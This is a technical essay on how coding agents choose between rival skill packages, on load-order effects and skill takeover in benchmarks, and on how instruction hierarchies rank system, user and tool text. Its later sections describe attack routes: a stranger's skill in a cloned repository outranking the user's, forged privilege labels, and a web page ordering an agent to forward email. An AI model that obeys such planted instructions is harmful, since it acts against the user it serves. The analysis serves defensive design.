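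Scripts could check 327 of the 921 requirements behind the fidelity score. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged the other 594 with the names of the skills masked, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of two human raters (0.78 on the same scale as before). The loss was 1.2 points on the requirements the model judged and 4.2 points on those the scripts checked. If the model's judgments had created the effect, the loss should have been larger on the requirements it judged. Errors in those judgments may well have made the effect look smaller.

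Two features of the design limit how well the figures apply to ordinary use. Because the catalog limit was raised, the models always received both descriptions, which many users' models would not. The tests could also include only skills that work offline, about half of those considered, which would have excluded any skill that calls a company's deployment service or ticket system.

### Why the task still succeeds

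Two skills compete because they do the same job, so either can usually finish it. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, agents completed 57.2% of tasks with only the installed skill and 58.1% with only the rival. The more fully the rival can replace the installed skill, the more likely the model is to confuse the two, and the harder it is to tell from task completion which one it used.

Many skills would not show up in such a test even without a rival, because removing a skill that doesn't raise the score can't be expected to lower it. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, 2026) evaluated 98 public software skills on real repositories. Of these, 92 had no statistically significant effect on the share of tests passed, and the average rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%.

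Skills can change what an agent does even when they barely change its pass rate, so substituting one for another may still matter. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, compared records of what an agent did with and without a skill on 49 tasks from the same benchmark. The average pass rate again moved by 0.3 points, but they counted 522 instances of recognisable changes in behaviour. Some were useful, such as a check for an easily missed case, and some were harmful, such as a setting copied from the skill into a project where it didn't fit. On 37 of the tasks, the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill, so the skill could barely raise its score. In other cases, a helpful and a harmful change could cancel out.

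The figure of 522 should be treated as approximate, because each task was run only once with the skill and once without, and two runs of the same agent differ somewhat anyway. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't control for this variation. Still, some of their patterns require text from the skill to appear in the agent's work, which chance alone would rarely produce.

A passing result can also hide a wrong choice of skill. In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave agents libraries containing the skills a task needed, two unrelated skills, and three that looked similar but didn't apply. They point out that an agent can open the wrong skill, skip required steps and still pass by trial and error, so they score the choice of skill, the steps, the order of work and the final checks separately from the result. Separate scores are also useful for training, because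 developers who treat every passing run as a good example may teach the next model to ignore the right skill.

Swapping one skill for another can still affect whether the task gets done. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared published skills aimed at the same task, running each with its original instructions. It used three combinations of model and harness on 23 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies skills along with its tasks and checks the results automatically. In 23.19% of the resulting groups, a skill that a search had ranked lower for relevance led to a higher pass rate than the one ranked first. The model's substitute may therefore be the better of the two skills.

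The pooled result from Yan and colleagues does not contradict this, because some rivals could help and others hurt while the average stays level. Their sample also leans towards normative skills, for which a capable model can finish the task without any skill. Users are more likely to notice a bad substitute for a capability skill, such as one containing the steps for an obscure file format, because the output fails.

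If `deploy` gets the application online more reliably than `acme-web-deploy`, the developer gains something from the substitution. But she still loses the staging step that her team agreed on, and a better completion rate is no reason to think the team's rule no longer matters. A benchmark that scores task completion and adherence to prescribed steps separately would let her weigh the gain against the loss. Han and colleagues already do this in Skill-Use, which has separate scores for prescribed steps, prohibitions and the task's outcome. Yan and colleagues propose that such benchmarks also install a rival skill alongside the one under test.

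### Listing order and location

Yan and colleagues found almost no bias towards the first item listed when models choose between skills. Other researchers have found a similar bias when models choose between equivalent tools, and people often favour the first item in a list.

Claude Code sorts each group of skills alphabetically by folder name, so the researchers could reverse the order only by renaming the rival, which they did by adding one character to the front of its name. The new name might itself affect the choice. To separate the two effects, they compared the reversals that should move the installed skill up the list, about half of them, with those that should move it down. A position effect would have opposite signs in the two groups, while a name effect would have the same sign in both. Position changed use of the installed skill by 0.6 points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.3),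 and the rival's odd new name raised it by 4.4 points. A user therefore gains little by moving a skill up the list, and more by attending to what the model reads about it. A hostile author would put effort into the description for the same reason.

Location mattered far more, as the 81 same-name pairs show:

| Where the rival was | Runs that used the installed project skill |
| --- | --- |
| Not installed | About 64% |
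| In a plugin | 58% |
| In the same project, with "-2" added to its name | About 47% |
| In the personal folder, hiding the project skill | 29% |

The rival did the least damage in a plugin, where the models rarely chose it, and the most in the personal folder.

In the last row, the model read the hidden skill's files in 29.2% of runs, which is surprising because the catalog had no entry for that skill. The files were still in the project folder, where an agent can come across them if it looks around the repository before starting work. Opus 5 read them in 53.1% of runs. Shadowing in Claude Code therefore hides a skill's catalog entry, but the agent can still find its files, so the override is less complete than Anthropic's precedence rule implies.

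The agent may still happen to follow some rules from a team's skill that has vanished from the catalog. But if a developer wanted her personal copy to replace the project's, the agent may mix in instructions she thought she had overridden. Yan and colleagues counted any reading of a skill's files as use, so the 29.2% doesn't measure how often the model obeyed what it read.

Models also differed in how many skills they opened. With both skills in the project, Opus 5 used both in 36.8% of runs and neither in 15.5%, while Haiku 4.5 used neither in 56.4%. A stronger model that reads both files is less exposed to substitution because it has at least read the installed skill's rules, but it then has to reconcile two sets of instructions.

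### A library of 202 skills

Most users with many skills have a few that are relevant to the task and many that aren't, rather than 202 ways of doing one job. Song and Wei (2026) studied that situation in *More Skills, Worse Agents?* and, unlike Yan and colleagues, found a large drop in completed tasks.

They used SkillsBench tasks with Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and kept only the 38 task-model combinations where each supplied skill raised the pass rate by at least 4%. They first gave the agent only the helpful skills for the task, then libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills that mixed the helpful ones with skills written for other tasks. The pass rate fell by 8, 14 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

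The last figure is easy to misread, because Song and Wei write in their abstract that performance falls "by up to 21%". "Up to" refers to the largest library, and the figure is an average over all 38 combinations at that size. Haiku lost 26 points and Sonnet 15. The drop is also in percentage points. The pass rate fell from roughly 47% to 27%, so the agents lost about two-fifths of their successes.

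Song and Wei consider two causes of this drop. The first, which they call "skill shadowing", is that the model selects a wrong skill, or none, when the library grows. Every helpful skill stays in the catalog in their experiment, and the harness hides nothing. The second is context overhead, where the model selects correctly but the longer catalog makes it do the task less well.

To separate the two, they sorted the runs by what the model had opened:

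| Skills the model opened | Share of runs, helpful skills only | Share of runs, 202 skills | Pass rate, helpful skills only | Pass rate, 202 skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only helpful ones | 88.0% | 52.6% | 52% | 45% |
| At least one unhelpful one | 0% | 8.9% | – | About 9% |
| None | 12.0% | 38.5% | 12% | 7% |

The overall pass rate is each group's share of runs multiplied by its pass rate, added up over the groups. Write s₀ and p₀ for a group's share and pass rate with only the helpful skills, and s₁ and p₁ for the same quantities with 202. The drop then splits exactly into two sums over the groups:

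drop = Σ s₀ (p₀ − p₁) + Σ (s₀ − s₁) p₁

The first sum uses the old shares and changes only the pass rates, which gives the context overhead. With the numbers above, it is 0.88 × 0.07 plus 0.12 × 0.05, or about 7 points. The second sum uses the new pass rates and changes only the shares, which gives the loss from selection. Song and Wei put this loss at 14 points, two-thirds of the total.

They conclude that selection is the main bottleneck and that context overhead is small. The first claim has better support than the second. The confidence interval for selection runs from 6 to 26 points, so some effect is very likely. The interval for context overhead runs from −13 to 25, which is compatible with no effect but also with one larger than the whole measured drop. The estimates also differ by model. For Haiku, selection accounted for 17 points and context for 9. For Sonnet, the estimates were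 4 and 11, and neither could be distinguished from zero. With 38 combinations and two models from one company, the study shows that wrong or missing selection can hurt performance substantially, but it doesn't establish that a longer catalog has little effect.

Their figures also show that opening the wrong skill was less common than opening none. With 202 skills, the models opened only unhelpful skills in 7.3% of runs and no skill in 38.5%. Haiku opened none in 65.9% of its runs. Sonnet kept opening skills but more often chose unhelpful ones. In a task about counting coins in a video game, for example, the agent repeatedly opened a skill called `video-frame-extraction` instead of the three skills that would have helped.

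Han and colleagues saw the same pattern when they put a needed skill among up to 29 randomly chosen others. When the agents failed, it was usually because they opened no skill at all. They rarely picked a wrong skill, and did so mainly when its broad description overlapped with the right skill's description.

An earlier experiment separates the effect of similarity from that of list length. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, pick the right skill from a list of 20. Both models were always right when the skills were clearly distinct. When the list contained ten skills and ten lookalikes, accuracy dropped by 18 to 30%. These figures probably don't carry over to current models, but the experiment still shows that lookalikes can cause errors even when the list doesn't get longer.

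Li's lookalike skills, however, did different jobs. One added numbers up and its neighbour averaged them, so a wrong choice gave a wrong answer. Song and Wei's library was broadly similar. Most of the other skills belonged to other tasks, and they kept only tasks on which the right skill improved the pass rate, so a bad choice shows up as a failed test. In Yan and colleagues' pairs, the replacement could do the work, and the pass rate did not change. The developer who has `deploy` and `acme-web-deploy` has a pair like Yan's. The application goes online either way, and she would have to look for the missing staging step to know which skill the model had used.

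## Load order and takeover: both packages in the model's context

If the developer's agent opens both `deploy` and `acme-web-deploy`, the model no longer has to choose a skill by its description, but the order of the two texts in its context may still affect what it does. A set of packages shows load-order dependence if an agent behaves differently when its harness loads or lists them in a different order.

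The test takes two runs with the same request. The harness loads package A and then B in the first run, and B and then A in a fresh session for the second. The model, harness version, settings and starting files must be identical. Most agents choose their words partly at random, so two runs in the same order can also differ. A difference between orders counts only if it is larger than this random variation. Researchers often avoid the problem with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely next token. A developer testing her own agent would have to repeat each order a few times.

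Load order decided the outcome if the winner changes when the two packages are swapped, and made no difference if the same package wins both runs. An average over many pairs can hide this effect. If the package that comes first always wins in half of the pairs and always loses in the other half, the average effect of order is zero, even though order decided every outcome.

Packages can have an order in three places: the registry where the harness stores those it has found, the catalog, and the context once their full texts are loaded.

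### Order in the registry

When a harness finds two skills with the same name, it can keep the first or overwrite it with the second. Either way, the loading order decides which skill wins, even if nobody intended that. Loomflow, a small agent framework, documents that it overwrites the earlier skill. Developers are meant to list the platform's default skills first, the user's next and the project's last, so that the project's copy replaces the others.

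When two skills share a name, Pi, an open-source coding agent, keeps the first one it finds. A user of version 0.64.0 wrote a skill called `web-fetch` to replace one of the same name from `oh-pi`, an add-on package, but Pi skipped the user's skill and loaded the package's. A developer had an AI agent find the cause, in a session log published on Traces. Pi gathered skills from packages first, then those listed in settings files, then those in the standard folders. The user's skill was in the last group, so Pi had already found the package's skill by the time it reached the user's. Packages took priority because of the order of three function calls, not because anyone had written a rule, and the same order applied to prompt templates and colour themes.

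Pi did show the user a list of skill conflicts, with a tick beside the package's copy and the word "skipped" beside the user's. Agent Skills' maintainers recommend this kind of warning, and it probably explains why the bug report was so precise.

The agent first proposed reversing the sequence. The developer asked whether Pi could leave the sequence alone and sort the results instead, since each result already included a record of its origin. The fix ranks paths that the user types on the command line first, followed by project skills, the user's skills, and skills from packages. Among project skills, and among the user's skills, one listed in settings takes precedence over one that Pi discovered by itself. Pi's release notes list the fix under version 0.65.1, which came out before mid-April 2026.

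The bug is fixed, but order still matters between packages. All packages share the lowest rank, and the sort keeps equally ranked skills in the order Pi read them. If two packages both contain a `web-fetch` skill and no higher-ranked source does, the one Pi reads first still wins.

An update can also change the order for everyone. In version 0.55.0, released on 24 February 2026, Pi's developers put project resources ahead of the user's own. Anyone with a skill of the same name in both places then got the project's skill instead of their own, even if they had changed neither file. The developers listed this as a breaking change in the release notes and advised users who relied on the old order to rename their resources.

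A harness can run the wrong tool even after the model has chosen correctly. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested four programs that connect models to MCP servers: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. They set up two servers that each offered a tool called `send_email`, and compared the tool the model asked for with the one that ran. Cursor put each server's name in front of the tool's name, so the model could tell the two apart, but it ignored this prefix when it made the call. As a result, it called the tool from the server listed first, whichever tool the model picked. In the run they published, the model had picked the tool from the server listed second.

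Cursor took the order of its tool list from a configuration file, so a user could change which server sent her email by moving a few lines. A model that truthfully reported its choice would have named a different server from the one that sent the email. A prefix therefore protects the user only if the harness still uses it when it runs the tool.

Only Cursor had this fault. Li and Gao reported it to the company, which acknowledged the behaviour and classed it as a functional issue. They don't report a fix, so it is unclear whether current versions of Cursor still do this.

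### Order in the catalog

In a catalog, a model might favour whatever it reads first. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied selection bias in groups of interchangeable tools and separated a preference for a position from a preference for a tool. To measure the preference for a tool, they average the model's choices over all orderings of the list and compare the result with an even split. If the K tools in a group receive average shares P₁ to P_K, the distance from an even split is

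½ Σ |P_k − 1/K|

With two tools, a model that always picks the first one listed scores 0, because each tool is listed first half the time. A model that always picks the same tool, wherever it is listed, scores ½. Shuffling the list before each request offsets a preference for the first position, but not a preference for one tool.

Shuffling the order makes sense for rival suppliers of the same service, who want equal treatment. It would not help a team that wants its own procedure to run every time, because any preference for the first position would then make the choice random. Shuffling would also make little difference for skills, since Yan and colleagues found that catalog order changed the use of the installed skill by only 0.6 points.

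That figure is an average, and individual cases did change. When Yan and colleagues reversed the list, the agent opened a different skill first in 79 combinations of a skill pair and a model. Some of these switches could also be due to chance or the rival's new name, but the switches show how much depends on which file the agent opens first. Within the same pair and model, the share of the installed skill's exclusive core functions that the agent fulfilled was 9.4 points lower in the run where it opened the rival first. In 97% of the runs where the agent opened the rival first, it did so before changing any file.

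### Takeover in a commit message

An agent that opens both files could in principle combine them. *One Skill Takes Over* tests whether models do. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad put two skills for the same job into the system prompt, told the model to follow every applicable rule of every loaded skill, and checked which rules the output followed.

Their benchmark, SkillClash, covers 16 jobs, such as writing a commit message, a bug report or a database query. Each job has two skills, and each skill has six rules and one worked example, a sample of finished output that follows those rules. The researchers wrote the skills themselves so that they could control how the rules interact and check every rule with a small program. They sorted the rules into four kinds, shown here for the two commit-message skills:

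| Kind of rule | `conventional-commits` | `ticket-first-commits` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradictory: no output can satisfy both | First line starts with a type of change, such as "feat:" | First line starts with the ticket number |
| Shared: both skills ask for the same thing | A "Tested:" line | A "Tested:" line |
| Entangled: both can hold if the output is arranged with care | Last line is "Signed-off-by:" and a name | Message ends with a "Refs:" line |
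| Exclusive: nothing in the other skill affects it (three per skill) | Lines for "Why:", "Risk:" and "BREAKING CHANGE:" | At least two bullet points, and lines for "Component:" and "Rollback:" |

The researchers asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for a commit message about splitting an audit log into pages. They gave it the ticket number, the author and the component. The model started the message with the ticket number, wrote bullet points, added the component, rollback and "Tested:" lines, and ended with "Refs:". It followed all six rules of `ticket-first-commits` but only one of the other skill's rules, the one that both skills share.

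Only one of the missing rules was incompatible with `ticket-first-commits`. A first line can't start with both "feat:" and a ticket number, but `ticket-first-commits` doesn't rule out a reason for the change or a risk rating. The two endings can also both appear if "Refs:" goes on the line above "Signed-off-by:". When the researchers swapped the two files, the same skill won again, so the commit message is a case of takeover that doesn't depend on load order.

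To score such outputs, the researchers named one skill in each pair as the primary, whose side of the contradiction should prevail, and ran each pair with each skill as the primary. A perfect output follows ten distinct rules: the primary's six, plus the other skill's entangled rule and three exclusive rules. Their program confirmed that a reference output for every case follows all ten, so no model failed because the task was impossible. They counted an output as a takeover if it followed all three exclusive rules of one skill and none of the other's.

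People may not notice all of these interactions either. A co-author who had not seen the labels found all 16 contradictory pairs of rules and all 16 shared pairs, but correctly labelled only eight of the 16 entangled pairs. The co-author mislabelled four of the rest as contradictions and missed the other four.

### Results on seven models

Razmara and colleagues tested five open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters and two much stronger ones, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With one skill loaded, the models followed 93 to 99% of its rules. When a second skill for the same job was also loaded, this fell to 61 to 62% for all seven models.

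An output that follows one skill completely and the other only on the shared rule satisfies 7 of the 12 rules, or 58%, counting the shared rule once for each skill. An output can satisfy at most 11 of the 12, or 92%. All seven models scored within four percentage points of 58%.

| Model | Takeover with both skills loaded | Takeover without the worked examples | Takeovers won by the first-listed skill |
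| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 78% | 34% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 22% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 7% | Not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 34% | 74% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49% | 19% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 41% | Not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | Not tested | 77% |

The stronger models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, dropped one skill's exclusive rules about as often as the small Qwen3-4B did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

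A longer prompt isn't the cause either, because compliance didn't change when the researchers loaded a skill for a different job next to the first one. The unrelated skill's rules didn't apply to the request, though, so this control didn't test whether the models could follow ten rules at once. When the researchers gave them the same rules in a single merged file with one good example, all seven models followed 96 to 99% of the compatible rules, so the number of rules can't explain the loss.

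Takeover rates varied widely by job. For daily status updates, every output from every model was a takeover. For database queries, the rate never exceeded 19%, because the two skills' rules apply to different parts of one statement and the models blended them. Even so, no model followed all the exclusive rules of both skills in more than 25% of its queries. GPT-4.1's incident reports never showed takeover, but none of them followed both sets of rules in full.

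### The worked examples

Most of the takeover comes from the worked example inside each skill, which shows the model what a finished answer looks like. The example in `ticket-first-commits` has no "Why:" line because its author didn't know about that rule. A model that copies the example's layout will leave the line out, even though the rules require it.

Removing both examples cut takeover on all six models that the researchers tested this way, from between 45 and 78% to between 7 and 41%. They then ran three further experiments, on four of the small models and the two strong ones:

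- They put both complete skills, examples included, into a single file. Takeover was still 34 to 73%, so having two separate files isn't the main problem.
- They left an example in only one of the two skills. On five of the models, that skill won most of the takeovers, and when the researchers moved the example to the other skill, the winner usually changed too. Phi-4-mini was the exception and kept following the second-listed skill.
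- They kept two files but ended both with the same example, one that follows both skills. Takeover fell to between 1 and 15%.

With the shared example, the share of outputs that followed all ten rules rose from 1% to 76% on Qwen3-235B and from 1% to 60% on GPT-4.1. The rules hadn't changed, so this is strong evidence that the models had been imitating the examples. A skill's author can also cause takeover with a good example, since no author can anticipate every skill that someone might install next to it.

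On some models, two skills for the same job interfere with each other even when their rules don't conflict, so examples don't explain everything. The researchers also removed the contradictory and entangled rules, which left two short lists that agreed completely. Based on how well Qwen3-235B followed each skill alone, it should have followed both sets of exclusive rules in about 80% of outputs if the skills hadn't affected each other, but it did so in only 48%. Three of the small models also fell clearly short of their predictions, while Mistral-7B didn't fall short at all and the result for Llama-3.1-8B was uncertain.

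In another experiment, the researchers compared the internal activity of three of the small models when the first-listed skill won and when the second-listed one did. They then added the difference to each model's activity during other tasks, to push it towards the skill that would otherwise have lost. This changed the winner in 38 to 49% of takeovers, whereas a random change of the same size did so in at most 3%. But adding the difference hardly ever made a model follow both skills. In these models, takeover seems to be more like a switch between two formats than a lapse of attention that a small push could correct.

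### Which position wins

Swapping the order of the two skills often changed the winner, but the favoured position depended on the model. The first-listed skill won 74% of takeovers on Llama-3.1-8B and 77% on GPT-4.1. It won 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and only 3% on Phi-4-mini.

These percentages also give a rough minimum for how many pairs show load-order dependence. Let f be the first-listed skill's share of takeovers, counted over both orders. If the same skill wins a pair in both orders, it was listed first once and second once, so the pair adds one half to the average. A pair in which the first-listed skill always wins adds 1, and a pair in which the second-listed skill always wins adds 0. Call the shares of these three groups F (fixed winner), P (first position wins) and S (second position wins). Then

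f = P + F/2, and because P + S + F = 1, P − S = 2f − 1

The winner changes with the order in at least |2f − 1| of the pairs, where f is the share of takeovers by the package in a given position. This gives a minimum of 54% of the pairs for GPT-4.1, 52% for Qwen2.5-7B, 48% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 94% for Phi-4-mini. These figures are approximate because the calculation assumes that each pair produces takeovers equally often in both orders. If f were exactly 50%, we couldn't tell whether order never matters or favours each position equally often.

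No load order reliably gets the team's skill followed on every model. If a harness lists that skill last, Phi-4-mini would usually follow it, but GPT-4.1 would usually follow the other one. A developer who switches models can therefore change which skill the agent follows without changing the files or their order.

The request, by contrast, made almost no difference to which package won. On the three models the researchers examined for this, the usual winner for a given pair and order won 96 to 99% of takeovers. This makes the two-run test useful in practice, because a developer who tries both orders on one or two requests learns what will happen on most others. However, the researchers used greedy decoding, and an agent that samples its words may be less consistent.

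### Why catalog order and context order differ

Catalog order barely mattered for Yan and colleagues, but the order of files in the context decides about half of the winners or more on four of the SkillClash models. These results are compatible because they concern different decisions. With a catalog, the model chooses which file to open, and the wording of the descriptions is a better basis for that choice than their position. Once both files are in the context, the model has to write the output itself. The context then contains two samples of finished output that both fit the request, and their position can decide which one the model imitates.

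The first line of the commit message may matter most here. It has to start with either "feat:" or a ticket number, and each opening appears in an example that the model can continue. This explanation is a guess, but it fits one result. On Qwen3-235B, after the researchers had removed the examples, also removing the contradictory rules reduced takeover from 41% to 28%.

The studies also used different models, since Yan and colleagues studied catalog order with three Claude models and none of the seven SkillClash models is a Claude. An experiment that varied both catalog order and load order on the same model would show how much of the contrast comes from the stage rather than the model.

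Everyday use may also produce less takeover than SkillClash. The benchmark's outputs are short texts in which nearly every line obeys some rule, and every skill has an example of exactly that text. Real skills often guide longer work with many files and commands, where no single example covers the whole result. Claude Code also delivers each skill as a separate message when the agent opens it, so the two skills may be far apart in the conversation.

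Razmara and colleagues looked for the effect in Yan and colleagues' published runs. When Claude Code used both skills, it met requirements specific to the installed skill about 8 points less often than when it had that skill alone. This drop is much smaller than the roughly 30-point loss in SkillClash, and it is only a correlation, since the agent decided when to open both files. Yan and colleagues found that Opus 5, which often reads both skills, lost nothing by opening the rival first, while Haiku 4.5 lost 22 points. A current model in a real harness can evidently do better than GPT-4.1 did with two files in its prompt. The benchmark is a closer match for short outputs with a fixed format, such as commit messages and status updates, so its results deserve more weight there.

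### How instruction files are joined

The order of skills in the context usually depends on when the agent or the user opens each one, while the harness sets the order of instruction files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code puts the organisation's CLAUDE.md first, then the user's own, then the project's files, from the top of the file system down to the folder where the user started the session. Within each folder, the private CLAUDE.local.md follows the shared CLAUDE.md. The instructions closest to the user's work therefore come last in the context at the start of a session.

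Codex joins its AGENTS.md files in the same direction, from the global file through the repository's root to the current folder, according to *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, an August 2026 blog post for Codex users.

This order only arranges the text and doesn't set precedence. Anthropic's warning that Claude "may pick one arbitrarily" applies to any two of these files that contradict each other. Anthropic is more explicit about the separate rule files that users can keep beside CLAUDE.md. It says that project rules come later in the context than the user's rules, but neither set overrides the other, and Claude may follow either one in a conflict. The SkillClash results suggest why a vendor would be reluctant to promise more, since the skill placed last nearly always wins on one model and usually loses on another. These results come from skills with worked examples, though, and most instruction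 files have none.

An arbitrary choice can still be consistent. In SkillClash, the winner hardly ever changed between requests as long as the files and their order stayed the same. A developer whose agent obeys the project's file ten times in a row may reasonably conclude that the project's file has priority. But she could lose that behaviour when she moves a file or changes models, and nothing in the files would explain why.

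The order can also change during a session, because Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md only when the agent works in that subfolder. Suppose the files in `apps/web` and `apps/api` contain opposite rules about error messages. If the agent works in `apps/web` first, that folder's rules come first in the context, but another request could reverse the order. When Claude Code summarises a long conversation, it reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but the subfolders' files return only when the agent next works there, so the order can change halfway through a task.

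### Many instructions at once

Even if no two files disagree, joining them may give a model dozens of rules, and it follows a smaller share of them as the number grows. The figures in the blog post come from a paper by Anand and Chattaraj (2026) with the same main title. They wrote 22 short instructions that a program can check, such as "output valid JSON" (a strict data format), "use at most 50 words" or "include the word 'therefore'", and gave three models random sets of 1 to 20 of them. With one instruction, all three models complied about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

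Part of that drop was unavoidable, because the researchers didn't remove combinations of instructions that can't all be followed. Of the 231 possible pairs, 15 are incompatible, and nine of those involve the JSON instruction. In one run with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON but broke four other instructions by doing so, including one for a heading and one for lower-case text, and gave no sign that it had dropped any. As in takeover, choosing one format led the model to break several instructions, but here most of them did conflict with that format.

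Other pairs failed even though a model could have satisfied both instructions. Sonnet always followed "exactly five bullet points" and always included a section of assumptions when given either instruction alone, but it never did both together. A careful writer could count the assumptions among the five bullets, so this pair is entangled in SkillClash's terms. Anand and Chattaraj put the share of such failures at about 12% of the satisfiable pairs. That figure is rough, since it falls just outside their own confidence interval of 4.6 to 11.6%.

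Conflicts between pairs don't explain the whole decline. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models but still declined the most, which suggests that the number of rules also matters. A team that finds a model ignoring a rule should therefore check how many rules the model receives before blaming a contradiction.

The same study includes something close to a load-order test. As a control for another experiment, Anand and Chattaraj had a program sort the 20 instructions by type, without rewording them:

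| Model | Followed in the original order | Followed after sorting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.7% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.4% | 21.4% |

Sonnet, the best of the three at following instructions, lost more than 12 points, while the averages for the other two hardly moved. Sonnet did just as badly, at 48.6%, when the researchers kept the order and padded the prompt with extra text, so it may react to any change in how the instructions are laid out, not only to their order. The other models' averages cover many sets and could hide larger shifts in both directions. Even so, a team that rearranges its instruction files without changing a word has reason to check the agent's behaviour again.

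## Authority: system prompt, package and user disagree

Authority is an author's right to give an instruction. It is a better reason for an agent to follow the instruction than the position of the text, although position can decide whether the agent does. Precedence, by contrast, is a rule in the software for which text to keep when packages compete.

The package that takes precedence may not come from the person with more authority. Claude Code gives a developer's own `deploy` package precedence over her team's without checking whether she is allowed to waive the team's rules. In a harness that gives precedence to the project's copy, a stranger's `deploy` package in a repository she has just cloned takes precedence over hers, even though the stranger has no right to direct her agent.

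An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions by authority, so that a model can tell which to follow when they conflict. In the usual ranking, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool output. The ranking is partly a defence against attacks. If a web page contains an order to forward the user's email, the model receives that order as tool output, so the user's request outranks it.

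### The vendors' rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions in five levels of authority and also defines a class of text with no authority.

| Level | Source of the instructions | Who can override them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a system message | OpenAI |
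| Developer | A company or person building on OpenAI's models | OpenAI |
| User | The person using the finished product | OpenAI and the developer |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Developers and users, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text, attachments, the model's own earlier messages | – |

These are the levels as of October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, making some small edits both times, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the levels. The word "developer" has a special meaning in this scheme. The developer with two `deploy` skills counts as a user because she types her requests into a finished agent.

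The model is supposed to collect every instruction in the Model Spec and in the unquoted text of the messages, and give each one the authority level of the section or message that contains it. It should then drop any instruction that conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level contradicts or makes irrelevant, or that looks like a mistake. It should follow all the instructions that remain.

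This procedure filters individual instructions rather than whole packages. Suppose a higher-ranked message contains the rule "never push", and the developer's `commit` skill has the rules "write a one-line message" and "push afterwards". The model should drop "push afterwards" and keep "write a one-line message". Shadowing and takeover both discard rules that this procedure would keep.

The levels also differ in how explicit an override has to be. A user can override a guideline without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user's request for a roast, which should generally prevail over a low-ranked default against abuse. No user can change the rule against helping with a bomb. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

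The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude ranks Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude), then users. In a genuine conflict between an operator and a user, Claude should lean towards the operator, unless that would mean harming the user, deceiving her against her interests or keeping her from urgent help. Operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not direct it to work against them. Claude should treat instructions inside documents and tool outputs as information, not as orders.

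Neither ranking has a separate place for a user's employer, a repository or the author of a package, and most conflicts between skills involve at least one of these.

### The rank of a skill

Skills have no dedicated message type, so the harness has to put a skill's text into an existing one. An agent that opens SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool receives the text as tool output. When a user types `/commit`, a harness may insert the same text as a user message. Some set-ups, including the SkillClash benchmark, put skills in the system prompt.

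Suppose the team's skill contains "Never push", and the user writes "commit this and push it". Under OpenAI's levels, the right response depends on how the file arrived:

| How the skill's text arrives | Its rank | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the product maker's own instructions | Developer or higher | Commit without pushing |
| As a user message | User | Follow whichever message came later |
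| As tool output | None, unless someone delegated authority to it | Push, if nobody did |

The harness usually loads a skill in response to a request, so the skill's text comes after the request. In the middle row, the rule that later messages win, read literally, would therefore let the skill cancel the request that caused the agent to load it. OpenAI also tells its models to respect the intent behind instructions, which should prevent this, but that depends on the model's judgement and not on the rank.

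**Rank by channel.** One option is to accept these results and let rank depend on the channel. The harness sets that rank, so the package's author can't forge it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose explicit privilege labels in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, but warn that an attacker could write a high privilege into a malicious instruction. Message types are harder to fake from inside a file.

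But the channel depends on how an engineer chose to load files, not on who wrote them. A security team's skill could have no authority because the agent read it from disk, and a hobbyist's plugin could outrank the user because another agent copies plugins into the system prompt. The same file would also change rank when a team switched agents.

**The installer's authority.** A skill could instead inherit the authority of the person who installed it, which handles the pushing case sensibly. If the user wrote "Never push" for herself last month, her new request replaces that rule. If her employer installed the rule to bind everyone, she can't waive it by asking.

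The harness can identify the folder a skill is in, but not who put it there or what that person was entitled to decide. A repository can hold rules from an employer, a colleague or a stranger. A user who clones a stranger's project has technically installed its skills, so if installing a skill gave it the user's authority, the stranger would gain hers. Even deliberately installing a package doesn't mean approving every line in it. For example, someone who installs a plugin to put websites online hasn't authorised its author to have the agent email her customers.

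**Only advice.** On this view, a skill's instructions are advice, and the user's request always prevails, so the agent pushes. This is defensible because the user is responsible for her work and could push by hand anyway. The drawback is that a ban on touching the live database then has no more authority than a tip about message length.

The view also fails when the user names a skill. Suppose she writes "use `acme-web-deploy` to put this online" while her own `deploy` is also in the context. She presumably wants the whole team procedure, including steps she doesn't remember. If the agent treats the staging step as a suggestion, naming the skill achieves little.

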